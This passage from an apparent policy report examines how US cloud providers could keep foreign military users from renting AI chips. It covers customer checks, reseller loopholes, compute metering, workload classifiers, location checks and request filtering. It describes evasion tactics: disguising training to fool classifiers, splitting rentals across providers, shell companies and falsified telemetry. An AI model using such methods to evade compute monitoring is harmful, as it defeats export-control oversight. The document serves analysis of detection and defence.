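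These conditions fit the problem better than the 2024 proposal. In the export regulations, "military end user" includes organisations whose work is intended to support military end uses, so it can cover a defence contractor as well as an army. The condition on weights addresses cases where a commercial company trains a model and gives it to the armed forces, which checking only the company's identity would miss. But the exporter gets much of its information from the data centre in China, and the list covers only the users intended at the time of the application. BIS says it will confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but confirming them inside China may be difficult.

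### One laboratory, step by step

Suppose an aerodynamics laboratory at a Chinese university gets half its money from a missile maker and half from civilian grants. It asks to rent 64 H200s for six months from a reseller in Singapore, which rents from a US provider. The order comes to about 1,000,000 TPP, a twelfth of the remote access rule's threshold, so its size alone does not trigger that rule. Assume for now that the reseller is honest and runs a full check on the laboratory.

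The reseller starts by collecting identity details. Egan and Heim propose that it ask for proof of incorporation, the registered office, a tax number and the names of directors, along with the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each owner and key person. The U.S. Department of Commerce wanted less information about directors, but it also wanted the source of payment, the places from which the customer would use the service, and the IP address and time of each access. From these details the reseller learns that its customer is a Chinese university but nothing about the missile maker, because the laboratory is part of the university and signs in the university's name.

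The provider then verifies the details, using documents, outside sources such as company registers, or both. Commerce's standard was a "reasonable belief" that the provider or reseller knew the customer's true identity. Each would have needed a written procedure setting out when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not form that belief. Verification catches customers who use a false identity, but not the laboratory, which uses its own identity and has genuine papers.

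The third step is to trace the owners. The test in both 2023–24 schemes is who the "beneficial owner" is, meaning a person who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. The test in the remote access rule is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Either test would reveal who is behind a simple subsidiary. But if five Chinese investors each held 20% of a Singapore company and none of them controlled it, neither test would reveal a Chinese owner. A public university has no shareholders, so tracing the laboratory's owners leads to the Chinese state, as it would for any public university in China.

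Ownership matters more if the laboratory rents through a shell company, which has no real business and only holds assets or signs contracts for somebody else. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it easier to find out who is behind a shell. In March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, so the register now does little to identify the owners of a US shell. A provider would have to check a Singapore shell in Singapore's records, where it may find only the name of a nominee.

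The reseller then screens the names it has collected against US government lists, chiefly the Treasury's sanctions list and the Entity List. If the university is Northwestern Polytechnical, screening identifies it immediately and costs almost nothing. But the lists are not always up to date. USTC found a supplier through its tender in April 2024, according to Reuters, and the Commerce Department added USTC to the Entity List in May.

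A list may also name only part of a university. The mechanical engineering department at Southern University of Science and Technology had been on the Unverified List, which requires extra care from exporters, since 2022, but the computer science department rented the A100s. A reseller would have to find out which department was signing and whether anyone from the listed department would use the server.

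A laboratory with a civilian grant might also work for a missile maker. If a provider asks the purpose of that work, the laboratory can truthfully answer "fluid-dynamics simulation". Egan and Heim would ask customers only for a high-level overview of their purpose, and they accept that such statements can be hard to verify. Providers would do better to ask who is paying for the work and who will receive the results, and to request a copy of the grant or contract. An honest laboratory would then name the missile maker, but these questions wouldn't expose a dishonest one, because it would submit the genuine paperwork for its civilian grant.

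China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it easy for customers to tell half-truths about their work, because the same staff and software can serve both civilian and military funders. It also means that refusing a customer with military ties can block civilian work. Baptista reports that Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200 chips for its management school, which may have wanted them for something ordinary.

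If a US provider asks what a customer's simulations are for, and the customer honestly answers that they are for a Chinese missile maker, the provider has the knowledge that triggers BIS's control on US persons and needs a licence to continue. This gives a provider that has seen no warning sign a reason not to ask.

The reseller now combines the answers into a risk score. Egan and Heim's suggested signs include:

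- owners, board members or internet addresses in a country of concern
- senior staff affiliated with research institutions from such a country
- large flows of data to or from it
- unclear sources of funding
- requests for far more computing than today's leading models need.

Most of these signs in effect measure how Chinese a customer is, so the laboratory and a games studio in Shanghai would both score high. Better signs of military work include defence contracts in tender databases and papers written jointly with weapons institutes. Reporters and researchers found the cases above largely in procurement records, and a provider could employ analysts who read Chinese to do the same. This work is slow, but extra spending on customer checks would probably do the most good here.

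Finally, the reseller repeats the check during service. Commerce would have required periodic re-verification and made customers report new owners. Egan and Heim also propose warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the computing threshold, and a new check if its use no longer fits its stated purpose. Repeated checks would have caught USTC's listing if the service had still been running in May. The laboratory's rental lasts only six months, so an annual review might miss it. Software can rerun the list comparison every day at little cost, and the reseller can ask about funders again whenever the customer renews or adds chips.

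### When the reseller is the weak point

A less careful reseller could skip all of this. The US provider's customer is then a genuine Singapore company with Singaporean owners. It is not on any list and its stated purpose is resale, so it passes every step. The reseller loses money each time it refuses a sale, so it has little reason to check the laboratory closely.

The U.S. Department of Commerce tried to deal with this by making the US provider answerable for its foreign resellers. Each reseller would have needed its own written identification programme, which the provider would have had to produce within ten days of a request. If the provider had evidence that a reseller was not running its programme, it would have had to take steps to close the account, and if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider would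 also have certified its own and its resellers' programmes every year, stating how many foreign customers remained unverified and when each of their accounts would be closed.

A written programme is weak evidence of what a reseller does in practice, though the figures on unverified customers would have given the department something to follow up. The proposal is also less clear about chains of resellers. If the Singapore company sells to a second reseller in Hong Kong, which sells to the laboratory, the Singapore company could correctly identify its own customer and still not know about the laboratory.

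Even without a final rule, a provider can write stricter terms into its contracts. It could require each reseller to open a separate account for every final user and hand over the user's name, so that the provider can do the list screening and ownership tracing itself. Resellers may resist, because a provider that knows who their customers are can poach them. A possible compromise comes from banking. FinCrime Institute's *FinCEN CDD Proposal* describes draft US rules that would let banks rely on outside sources for customer checks while remaining liable for the result. A cloud provider with the same liability could accept a reseller's checks, but would have a strong reason to test them. Outsiders could make test purchases to see whether the provider was doing so.

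Contracts with resellers don't cover a company that hides that it is reselling. The laboratory's supplier could tell the provider that it wants 64 chips for its own research, then give the laboratory the password. Some of the intermediaries in the Chinese tenders may have worked this way. A provider might notice logins from an unexpected country, but the user can disguise its internet address. The provider would do better to compare new customers with known procurement networks, such as the 374 companies that Costello traced, although a network can always register new companies.

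### Lessons from banks, and the objections

US banks must identify customers and their beneficial owners, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but more customers also began evading the rules by splitting their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

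The rise in reports is good evidence that penalties change what banks do, but weaker evidence that the checks stop laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. That figure leaves out any laundering that the checks deter, so it understates their effect. Still, it is a modest result for a system that cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, by an estimate that Egan and Heim cite.

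Cloud providers have some advantages over banks. A provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, while a bank that discovers a bad transfer may find the money gone. Splitting a very large training run between providers wastes computing, because the chips need fast connections to each other. To catch customers who do it anyway, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. They warn that providers would need legal guidance first, since US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information. Neither the wasted computing nor the customer matching does much to stop the laboratory, whose 64 chips are few enough to rent from one provider. Cloud providers also have no equivalent of the international body that sets common standards for banks, or of the 166 national intelligence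 units that share what they find.

On cost, Egan and Heim reply that few customers would be affected. Anyone spending tens of millions of dollars on computing already negotiates with a sales team, and will have its ownership papers ready because its bank asked for them. This is convincing for a scheme that starts at the scale of GPT-4, but much less so for military work, because a check meant to find eight-chip servers has to reach many small customers. Egan and Heim mention a tiered system, with light checks for everybody and full checks for the largest users. For military work, it would make more sense to base the tiers on risk than on size. Anyone could rent an ordinary web server after a light check, but customers who wanted advanced AI chips would get a full check if they had links to a D:5 country or came through a reseller.

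Allison and Triolo warn that providers would have to rely on customers for much of the information and might not collect enough for officials to judge the risk. They answer the general complaint about burden much as Egan and Heim do, saying that officials could present the rules as narrowly targeted at a handful of foreign companies. That is true of the reports on large AI models, but the identity checks in the same proposal covered every foreign account.

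The privacy objection is partly about data and partly about trust in the US government. Egan and Heim point out that their scheme relies on identity papers and billing records, so the provider never needs to open a customer's code or data. But passport numbers and home addresses are sensitive too. Commerce's proposal would have required providers to keep identity records for at least two years after an account closed, protect them with encryption or something similar, and limit access to staff with a need to know. These safeguards would reduce the risk of a leak, but they wouldn't help customers who worry that the US government will see their records.

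Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts had warned President Macron about privacy and trade secrets, and about the rules reinforcing American dominance. They suggest that AI developers could report to their own governments, which would then share selected information under agreed criteria. Allies might find this easier to accept, but it would work less well for the laboratory, because it would be reporting to the Chinese government.

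## Metering computation and classifying workloads

A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer has used and infer what kind of job is running, such as training a model or simulating airflow, without reading the customer's code or files. Heim and colleagues call the first compute accounting and the second workload classification.

### Counting operations

An AI chip mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and each multiplication or addition counts as one operation. The total for a customer is:

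operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is usually well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The provider gets the number of chips and the rental time from its billing records, and the peak speed from the manufacturer, so it only has to estimate utilisation. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one example. The calculations below assume 40%, and using 34% would lower the totals by 15%.

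A provider can also assume 100% utilisation to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. This limit is useful even if the provider does not know what is running, because no single job can have been larger than the total. For a closer estimate, the provider can read on-chip counters of executed instructions or measure the data moving in and out of the chips' memory. Power draw also helps, although it does not rise in proportion to the work.

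### The legal threshold in chips and racks

The remote access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is based on how fast the chips at one data centre, or at several linked ones, could work, not on how many operations the customer has run. A provider can therefore apply the threshold by counting chips.

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a reference page for a university cluster, gives half that speed without sparsity. TPP uses the lower speed, so an H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The table repeats the calculation for two Nvidia racks, the GB200, with 72 Blackwell chips, and the newer GB300, with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, publishes speeds per chip that match Nvidia's.

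| Hardware | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Amount that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| One GB200 rack | 720,000 | 4 | 2,880,000 | 4.2 racks (300 chips) |
| One GB300 rack | 1,080,000 | 4 | 4,320,000 | 2.8 racks (200 chips) |

If the 32 racks that INF Tech reportedly used in Indonesia were GB200s, they came to about 92,000,000 TPP, nearly eight times the threshold.

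Because the rule counts capacity, the length of the rental makes no difference. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold and can perform about 8.7 × 10^24 operations. A company that rents 760 for a week exceeds it, although it can perform only about 1.8 × 10^23, roughly a fiftieth as many. (These figures use the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. That is 989 trillion operations a second without sparsity.)

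At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the total at which the revoked 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run. The remote access rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than that order did.

TPP is a poor guide to how useful a machine is for simulating a missile. Physics simulations often use 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly than shorter ones. Nvidia lists the H100's top speed as 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a server with eight of them can reach 536 trillion. It lists only 100 trillion for a GB300 rack. The rack has 34 times the server's TPP but less than a fifth of its 64-bit speed. Unless an engineer can rewrite the simulation to use shorter numbers, the older, smaller server suits it better, even though the server's TPP is far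 below the threshold.

### How little computing a military job may need

The intelligence service described earlier wants to adapt an open language model to intercepted messages. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the service has a billion tokens of text, very roughly 750 million words. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. The job therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations.

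Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would finish the job in about 37 hours. Eight H100s are about 1% of the legal threshold, as is each eight-chip server that Northwestern Polytechnical rented. The job needs only about 0.02% of the operations that 758 chips can perform in 90 days. The service might instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small fraction of the parameters and takes less memory and usually less time.

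Running the finished model also takes little computation. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, because the chips only have to produce an answer, not work out how to adjust the model. Processing a million messages a day, at 200 tokens each, would take about 2.8 × 10^19 operations. The same eight chips could do that in two and a half hours, or in ten hours at 10% utilisation.

So a provider cannot find this kind of work by looking for large customers. It could lower its own threshold to eight chips, but a great many ordinary businesses would then meet it, and the amount of computing they used would be almost no help in deciding which of them to worry about.

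Metering is much better suited to applying the remote access rule, because a provider has to know when a Chinese customer is about to pass the limit. It is also relevant to large military projects, such as training a big model from scratch for an army. If officials suspect that a customer trained a particular model, billing records can also show whether the customer ever rented enough chips from that provider to do so.

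### Recognising the kind of job

A provider classifies a job by comparing its measurements with the patterns that different types of job usually produce. The table gives typical patterns, though real jobs vary a good deal.

| Signal | Training | Running a finished model (inference) | Physics simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip use | High and fairly constant | Rises and falls with requests | Usually steady, often with 64-bit numbers |
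| Chip memory | Holds the model and the data for updating it | Holds the model and current requests | Holds the state of the simulated object |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, at regular intervals | Lighter, unless the model is spread over many chips | Regular exchanges between neighbouring parts of the simulation |
| Traffic to the outside | Little during the run | Requests in, answers out | Little until the results are ready |
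| Power | High, with a repeating dip | Uneven | Steady or repeating |
| Duration | Hours to months, then stops | Continues as long as the service does | Hours to weeks |

Training and inference differ enough in their power use to matter to the engineers who plan data centres. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which training came within about 3% of the available power, because all the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21% unused.

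Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that classifying workloads was "likely feasible" for large-scale training and inference. The simplest method uses only the type and number of chips and the speed of the connections between them. A more precise method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on measurements from the servers. They cite work in which classifiers distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre.

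They also give reasons to expect worse results in a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had tested only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists classifying workloads reliably from data that providers already hold as an open problem, as well as doing so when customers disguise their jobs.

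### Experiments with disguised training

Three experiments from 2026 tested how well a classifier works when someone is trying to fool it. The broadest, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, using the chips' own once-a-second readings of measures such as power, temperature and memory in use. Of these runs, 867 were training (nearly half of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 65 runs of scientific computing.

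The classifier was 98.2% accurate at determining whether a job was training. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other jobs as training. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a model of chip they had left out while building it, accuracy was at least 99.4%. This is encouraging for providers because they install new kinds of chip every year or two.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds designing new disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It caught every disguise it had already seen. Its detection rate averaged 95.2% on types of disguise withheld from the classifier's training, excluding the hardest cases. In those cases, the person hiding the training had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier, and detection fell to between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6%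 of it. This is encouraging for detecting very large training runs, but small military jobs are closer to the single-chip cases where disguise worked best.

These results depend on readings that have not been falsified. A provider can usually trust the readings when it rents out virtual machines, because it controls the underlying software. On bare metal, the customer controls the operating system and could report false values. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses a similar case by using the timing and memory behaviour of computations as signs that a chip is in use, though this is far less informative than knowing what the chip is computing.

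In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured an H200's power use with a probe clamped around its power cables, rather than relying on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary jobs, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was recognisable mainly because power dips briefly each time the chip updates the model's parameters.

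They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. A classifier trained on the other three disguises detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. The exception mixed LoRA with ordinary use of the model, and the classifier detected between 48% and 88% of it. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so a new one might evade detection more often. They used only one chip, and a provider would need to install many probes to use the method across a data centre.

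A single meter for a whole building would be cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the power fluctuations of large training runs, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without training. The best disguise hid training in 73% of samples, but the method still detected 87% of the disguised runs within a day.

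This evidence is weaker because all the power data were simulated. One job also accounted for 90% of the simulated computing load at its peak, unlike in a public cloud, where hundreds of customers share a building. A provider would have to measure racks separately, and even then it probably couldn't pick out an eight-chip job from those around it. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that their method detects a rhythm, not training itself, so other software with a similar cycle can set off the alarm. A physics simulation that pauses to exchange results after each step might well do so.

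The four ways of disguising training that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut its speed by 28% to 69%, and the most effective disguises in the study by Kimpson and colleagues needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. This would be a heavy burden for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. For the intelligence service with eight H100s, even a 69% slowdown would only stretch the job from 37 hours to about five days. Methods that rely on making disguise slow or compute-intensive therefore do little against small jobs.

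A foreign military or intelligence service may not need to disguise training as another kind of workload, because training a model on rented chips is usually legal and extremely common. The service can train openly and say that the model is for a law firm. Developers would have a reason to disguise training under proposals to regulate the largest AI models, because those proposals aim to detect training above a certain size.

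### Work split between accounts and providers

A customer that wants more computing than a threshold allows can split the work. It might run one part after another under different accounts, or run several parts at once with different providers and combine the results. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the similar offence in banking.

Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect training runs by first sorting jobs according to total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between servers. The provider labels a job "training" if it exceeds the limits on all three measures or the customer declares it as training, and "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two. The suggested limit for total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the 2023 reporting threshold, so that the provider also notices parts of a larger run.

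The method then combines a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, and separately combines those that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data. If a combined total or speed is high enough, somebody inspects the customer. Adding fake activity to a job does not help the customer avoid inspection, because it can only increase the computing the provider measures.

This is an argument about what should work and not an experiment, and it rests on several assumptions:

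- Fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs.
- Each provider knows who its customers really are.
- Providers share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- The customer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The assumption about sharing reports is far from current practice. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in June that US cloud providers had no binding duty to share customer information with the government. The November rule did not create a common register of jobs. A customer that rents through two shell companies would also appear as two customers unless identity checks found the common owner.

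The remote access rule may even make it lawful to split a rental between providers, because chips at unlinked data centres do not count together towards its threshold. Two providers could each serve the same Chinese company below the threshold. Neither would know about the other's rental, and it is not clear that either would be breaking the rule even if it knew.

New training methods are making detection harder. Seferis and Fist describe experiments that cut communication between servers about 500-fold, but discount the results because the experiments used only 32 chips in total and models of up to a billion parameters. That objection is reasonable for the world's largest AI models but weaker for military work, since a model that recognises tanks in aerial photographs can have fewer than a billion parameters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect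 such methods to increase the risk of structuring and make training harder to detect.

The 70-billion-parameter job would need to be more than 2,000 times larger to reach Seferis and Fist's limit of 10^24 operations, so their method is more relevant when a military wants to train a very large model of its own.

Heim and Egan give another reason to watch total small-scale rental. Chinese organisations could send many small, harmless jobs to foreign clouds to free their own chips at home for more important work. If some of that work were military, the rented chips would support it indirectly while running nothing suspicious. Totals by country could reveal such a shift even though classifying individual jobs could not.

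### From the kind of job to its purpose

Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish the missile simulation described earlier from the space capsule simulation, because both are about equally likely to produce the same measurements. Measurements are evidence that a job is military only if a military job is more likely than a civilian one to produce them.

The experiments do not contradict this, because their classifiers learned to recognise training, inference and other kinds of computing, none of which is a military category. A provider could try to build a classifier for military work, but it would need labelled examples of real military jobs, and those jobs would have to differ physically from their civilian equivalents.

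Very detailed measurements might distinguish military from civilian work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and to reconstruct text that users had entered. A provider that used these methods on its customers might well discover a military purpose. But it would be reading their data, and customers who object to a provider opening their files would object to this for the same reason.

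Knowing what kind of job a customer is running is more useful when the provider can compare it with the customer's stated purpose. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they will use the chips for, checking the declaration with an automatic classifier, and following up when the result is unclear. For example, a customer that says it measures queues at airports should be running a vision model on incoming video. If its chips instead spend three weeks on 64-bit simulation with almost no outside traffic, the declaration is probably incomplete or false.

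How much a mismatch proves depends on how often honest customers produce one. If, for illustration, classification errors and changes of plan cause a mismatch for 5% of honest customers, and 50% of dishonest customers produce one, a mismatch makes the odds of dishonesty ten times higher. That increase would matter much more for a customer whose ownership papers had already raised doubts than for one with a long and ordinary record. Even a dishonest customer may be hiding something other than military work, such as cryptocurrency mining.

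Comparing jobs with declarations catches customers who lie about what they are computing, but it misses those like the university laboratory, which describes its computing truthfully without saying whom it is for.

The same comparison can expose a customer that is secretly reselling access. If a customer claims to be one small research group but runs many unrelated kinds of job around the clock, other people are probably using its account, and the provider can ask who they are. This may be the most useful thing classification can do about military work, because it gives the provider a reason to check the identity of the actual user.

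Classification could also help a provider that relies on the exemption for recommender systems notice when a customer is training a language model instead. The MIT result suggests that a classifier can often distinguish model designs, at least when nobody disguises the workload. The 2026 experiments dealt mainly with language and image models, so providers would have to run their own tests on recommender systems.

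If a cluster's use differs greatly from its declared purpose, the provider may have to ask why, because the mismatch could reasonably count as a warning sign under BIS's guidance. A provider that noticed the mismatch and asked no questions would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

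## Limits built into the data centre, the software and the chip

Measurements cover only work that a customer has already started. A provider can also limit in advance what a customer can do, through the building's security, the software it offers and the features of its chips. Engineers designed many of these limits to stop people from stealing chips or AI models, so some do little to restrict a customer who rents a chip and uses it from abroad.

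### Security at the site

Fences, guards and locked cages stop people from removing chips from a data centre or attaching unrecorded equipment. They won't stop an arms company from training a drone's vision model on a rented cluster, because the company can do that remotely. They also protect the records that other guardrails depend on, as long as the provider can trust its own staff. An employee with the right permissions could open an account that skips the customer checks, or delete the log of who used a machine. Providers reduce this risk by vetting staff, requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes, and copying logs to a system that the machines' administrators can't edit.

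A provider can also put customers from D:5 countries on a separate network with no fast link to its other chips. This makes it harder for a customer to expand its cluster unnoticed, and may stop BIS from adding two sites together under the remote access rule. But the provider can then no longer shift spare chips between the two groups.

BIS has written some of these measures into its programme for validated end users (VEUs), which are foreign data centres that it approves in advance to receive controlled chips. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres outside D:5 countries. An approved site can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, an applicant may have to provide:

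- a list of current and potential customers
- its physical security and its "logical" security, meaning controls such as passwords and permissions
- its rules on which employees can enter the building or log in to the machines
- its plans for cybersecurity, logging and monitoring
- a description of its network.

BIS also asks about any business the applicant does with government or military organisations. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decide on the application together, and the host country's government has to give its own assurances.

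BIS sets out the conditions in a letter to the operator. They can include inspections, a ban on access by people who work for organisations of concern, and a cap on the computing power those organisations receive. Every six months the operator must report which chips it has, how it is using them, who its customers are and what each customer does with the chips. No general rule requires data centres in the United States to report this much to BIS.

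The customer list is probably the most useful part for finding military work, because officials can compare it with intelligence that the provider doesn't have. The descriptions of use are weaker evidence, since the operator may only be repeating what its customers told it.

It is less clear which security standards BIS now applies. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* requires an operator to have a credible plan or a proven record on physical, cyber and personnel security, and CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still contained it in August 2026. But the supplement came from a January 2025 rule, and four months later BIS said it would not enforce that rule. Outsiders would also struggle to judge the terms of an approval, because BIS names approved end users in its regulations but puts their conditions in the approval letters.

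### What Microsoft and G42 promised

Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is a prominent example of a US provider promising security in return for permission to export chips. US officials had worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a security agreement worked out with the US and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

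Axios reported in December 2024 that the US government had licensed chips for a Microsoft-run site in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, anyone on the Entity List, and people working for organisations headquartered in China. Axios described the condition as a limit on access to the facility, so it's unclear how far it covered customers who only connect remotely.

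In November 2025 Microsoft said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the country and had received licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400. If Microsoft calculated these equivalents by TPP, the chips already there had a combined TPP of about 107,000,000, or nine times the threshold in the remote access rule. The Commerce Department also authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

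The investment, the chips and the licences are public knowledge. The full security agreement and the licence conditions don't appear to be public, and neither does any independent audit of them. Two administrations approved exports, which is some evidence that the security is real, but they also had diplomatic and commercial reasons to do so. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft or G42 has ever turned away a customer because of the agreement.

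### Caps, approved software and limits on exporting models

Cloud providers already limit how many AI chips a new account can rent, to prevent fraud and ration scarce capacity. A provider could set a lower limit for customers with a Chinese ultimate parent, such as 750 H200s across all linked sites, which is just under the threshold. It could also refuse them fast connections between servers, which would make it much harder to train a large model. Both limits are easy to enforce because the provider's software allocates the machines. Neither would affect the intelligence service in the earlier example, which needs only eight chips in one server.

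A provider can also allow its machines to start only from approved machine images, which are copies of a disk containing an operating system and programs. It can check each image's hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters the file. But a customer that can write its own code can do almost anything with a general-purpose image. It can just as easily use an approved machine-learning image to train a model that recognises tanks as one that counts lorries.

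The restriction works better when the provider offers a closed application that lets customers supply data but not code. For example, a provider might rent out a crop-monitoring program without the tools for retraining it. This would suit only some customers, because many rent machines in order to run their own code.

Some AI companies limit outgoing data to protect their own models from theft. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it over a connection limited to one megabit a second would take 13 days, which gives the company time to notice. A small vision model with 100 million parameters takes up about 200 megabytes and could be copied in 27 minutes. A file of LoRA changes to a larger model can be about as small.

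The arms company also isn't stealing anything, because it owns the model. To stop it, the provider would have to ban the customer from taking the finished model out of the cloud. The ban would be a real obstacle for a drone that has to carry its model on board, but would matter much less for a surveillance system, which can leave the model in the cloud and receive only the alerts. Most civilian customers expect to take their models with them, so a provider could reasonably impose the ban only on customers whose identity checks had raised doubts.

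### Filtering requests to a managed model

The provider can control much more if it offers these customers a managed AI service instead of renting them machines. One classifier can score each request for signs of a prohibited use before the model answers, and another can check the answer. Depending on the score, the provider can allow the request, refuse it or pass it to a human reviewer. Filters like these could have screened requests from some buyers in the Chinese tender records, such as the chip-design centre that wanted to use Claude 3.

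In February 2025, OpenAI gave an example of how revealing requests can be. It had banned accounts, probably originating in China, that used ChatGPT to edit code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests in Western countries. The users had more or less described their product in their requests. But the tool appeared to run at least partly on Llama, an open model from Meta, so banning the accounts did not switch it off.

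Patterns across many requests often reveal more than any single request. A request to translate one radio message could come from a journalist or a language student, but an account that sends thousands a day, with unit names and coordinates, is harder to explain. The provider has to keep records for a while to see such a pattern, but some business customers pay for a service that doesn't store their requests. Filters also make mistakes. If a service handled ten million innocent requests a day and its filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would face 10,000 false alarms daily.

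Some providers also offer managed fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model and keeps it. If the intelligence service used this to adapt a model to intercepted messages, the provider could scan the messages and would hold the only copy of the new model. This is a much stronger safeguard than measuring the same job on rented chips.

A customer that expects to fail these checks can run an open model on rented machines, so filtering works only if the provider also controls who can rent them. A provider could offer managed services widely and reserve rented AI chips for customers that have passed a full check of their ownership, funders and users. An honest Chinese company might reasonably object that this forces it to show its data to an American company.

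### Finding out where a chip is

Location verification is meant to reveal whether someone has moved a chip to a country where it isn't allowed. Suppose BIS wants to know whether a chip approved for Singapore is still there. A trusted computer nearby, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

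The landmark server also times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply over fibre that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request must come from within about 500 kilometres. If the chip were in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method can fail if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in a device near the landmark server. Slow networks can also make a chip in a permitted location seem too far away.

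Nvidia already offers a location-checking tool called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as free, open-source software that also monitors chips' condition and cryptographically verifies their integrity. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify their chips for BIS audits.

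Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Location checks can't detect the misuse of a rented chip, because the chip stays where it is supposed to be. The chips that INF Tech reportedly used in Indonesia would have passed every such check. The checks can still make smuggling harder and help BIS confirm how many chips a foreign data centre holds.

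### How confidential computing works

Encryption can protect data in storage and on a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before calculating with them. Confidential computing protects them at that stage too. With a recent Nvidia chip, the process is roughly this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate that other people can use to check the chip's signatures.
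2. The customer starts a virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor that encrypts the machine's memory. The provider's software can start and stop the machine but can't read its contents.
3. The AI chip starts in a protected mode and blocks outside access to its own memory.
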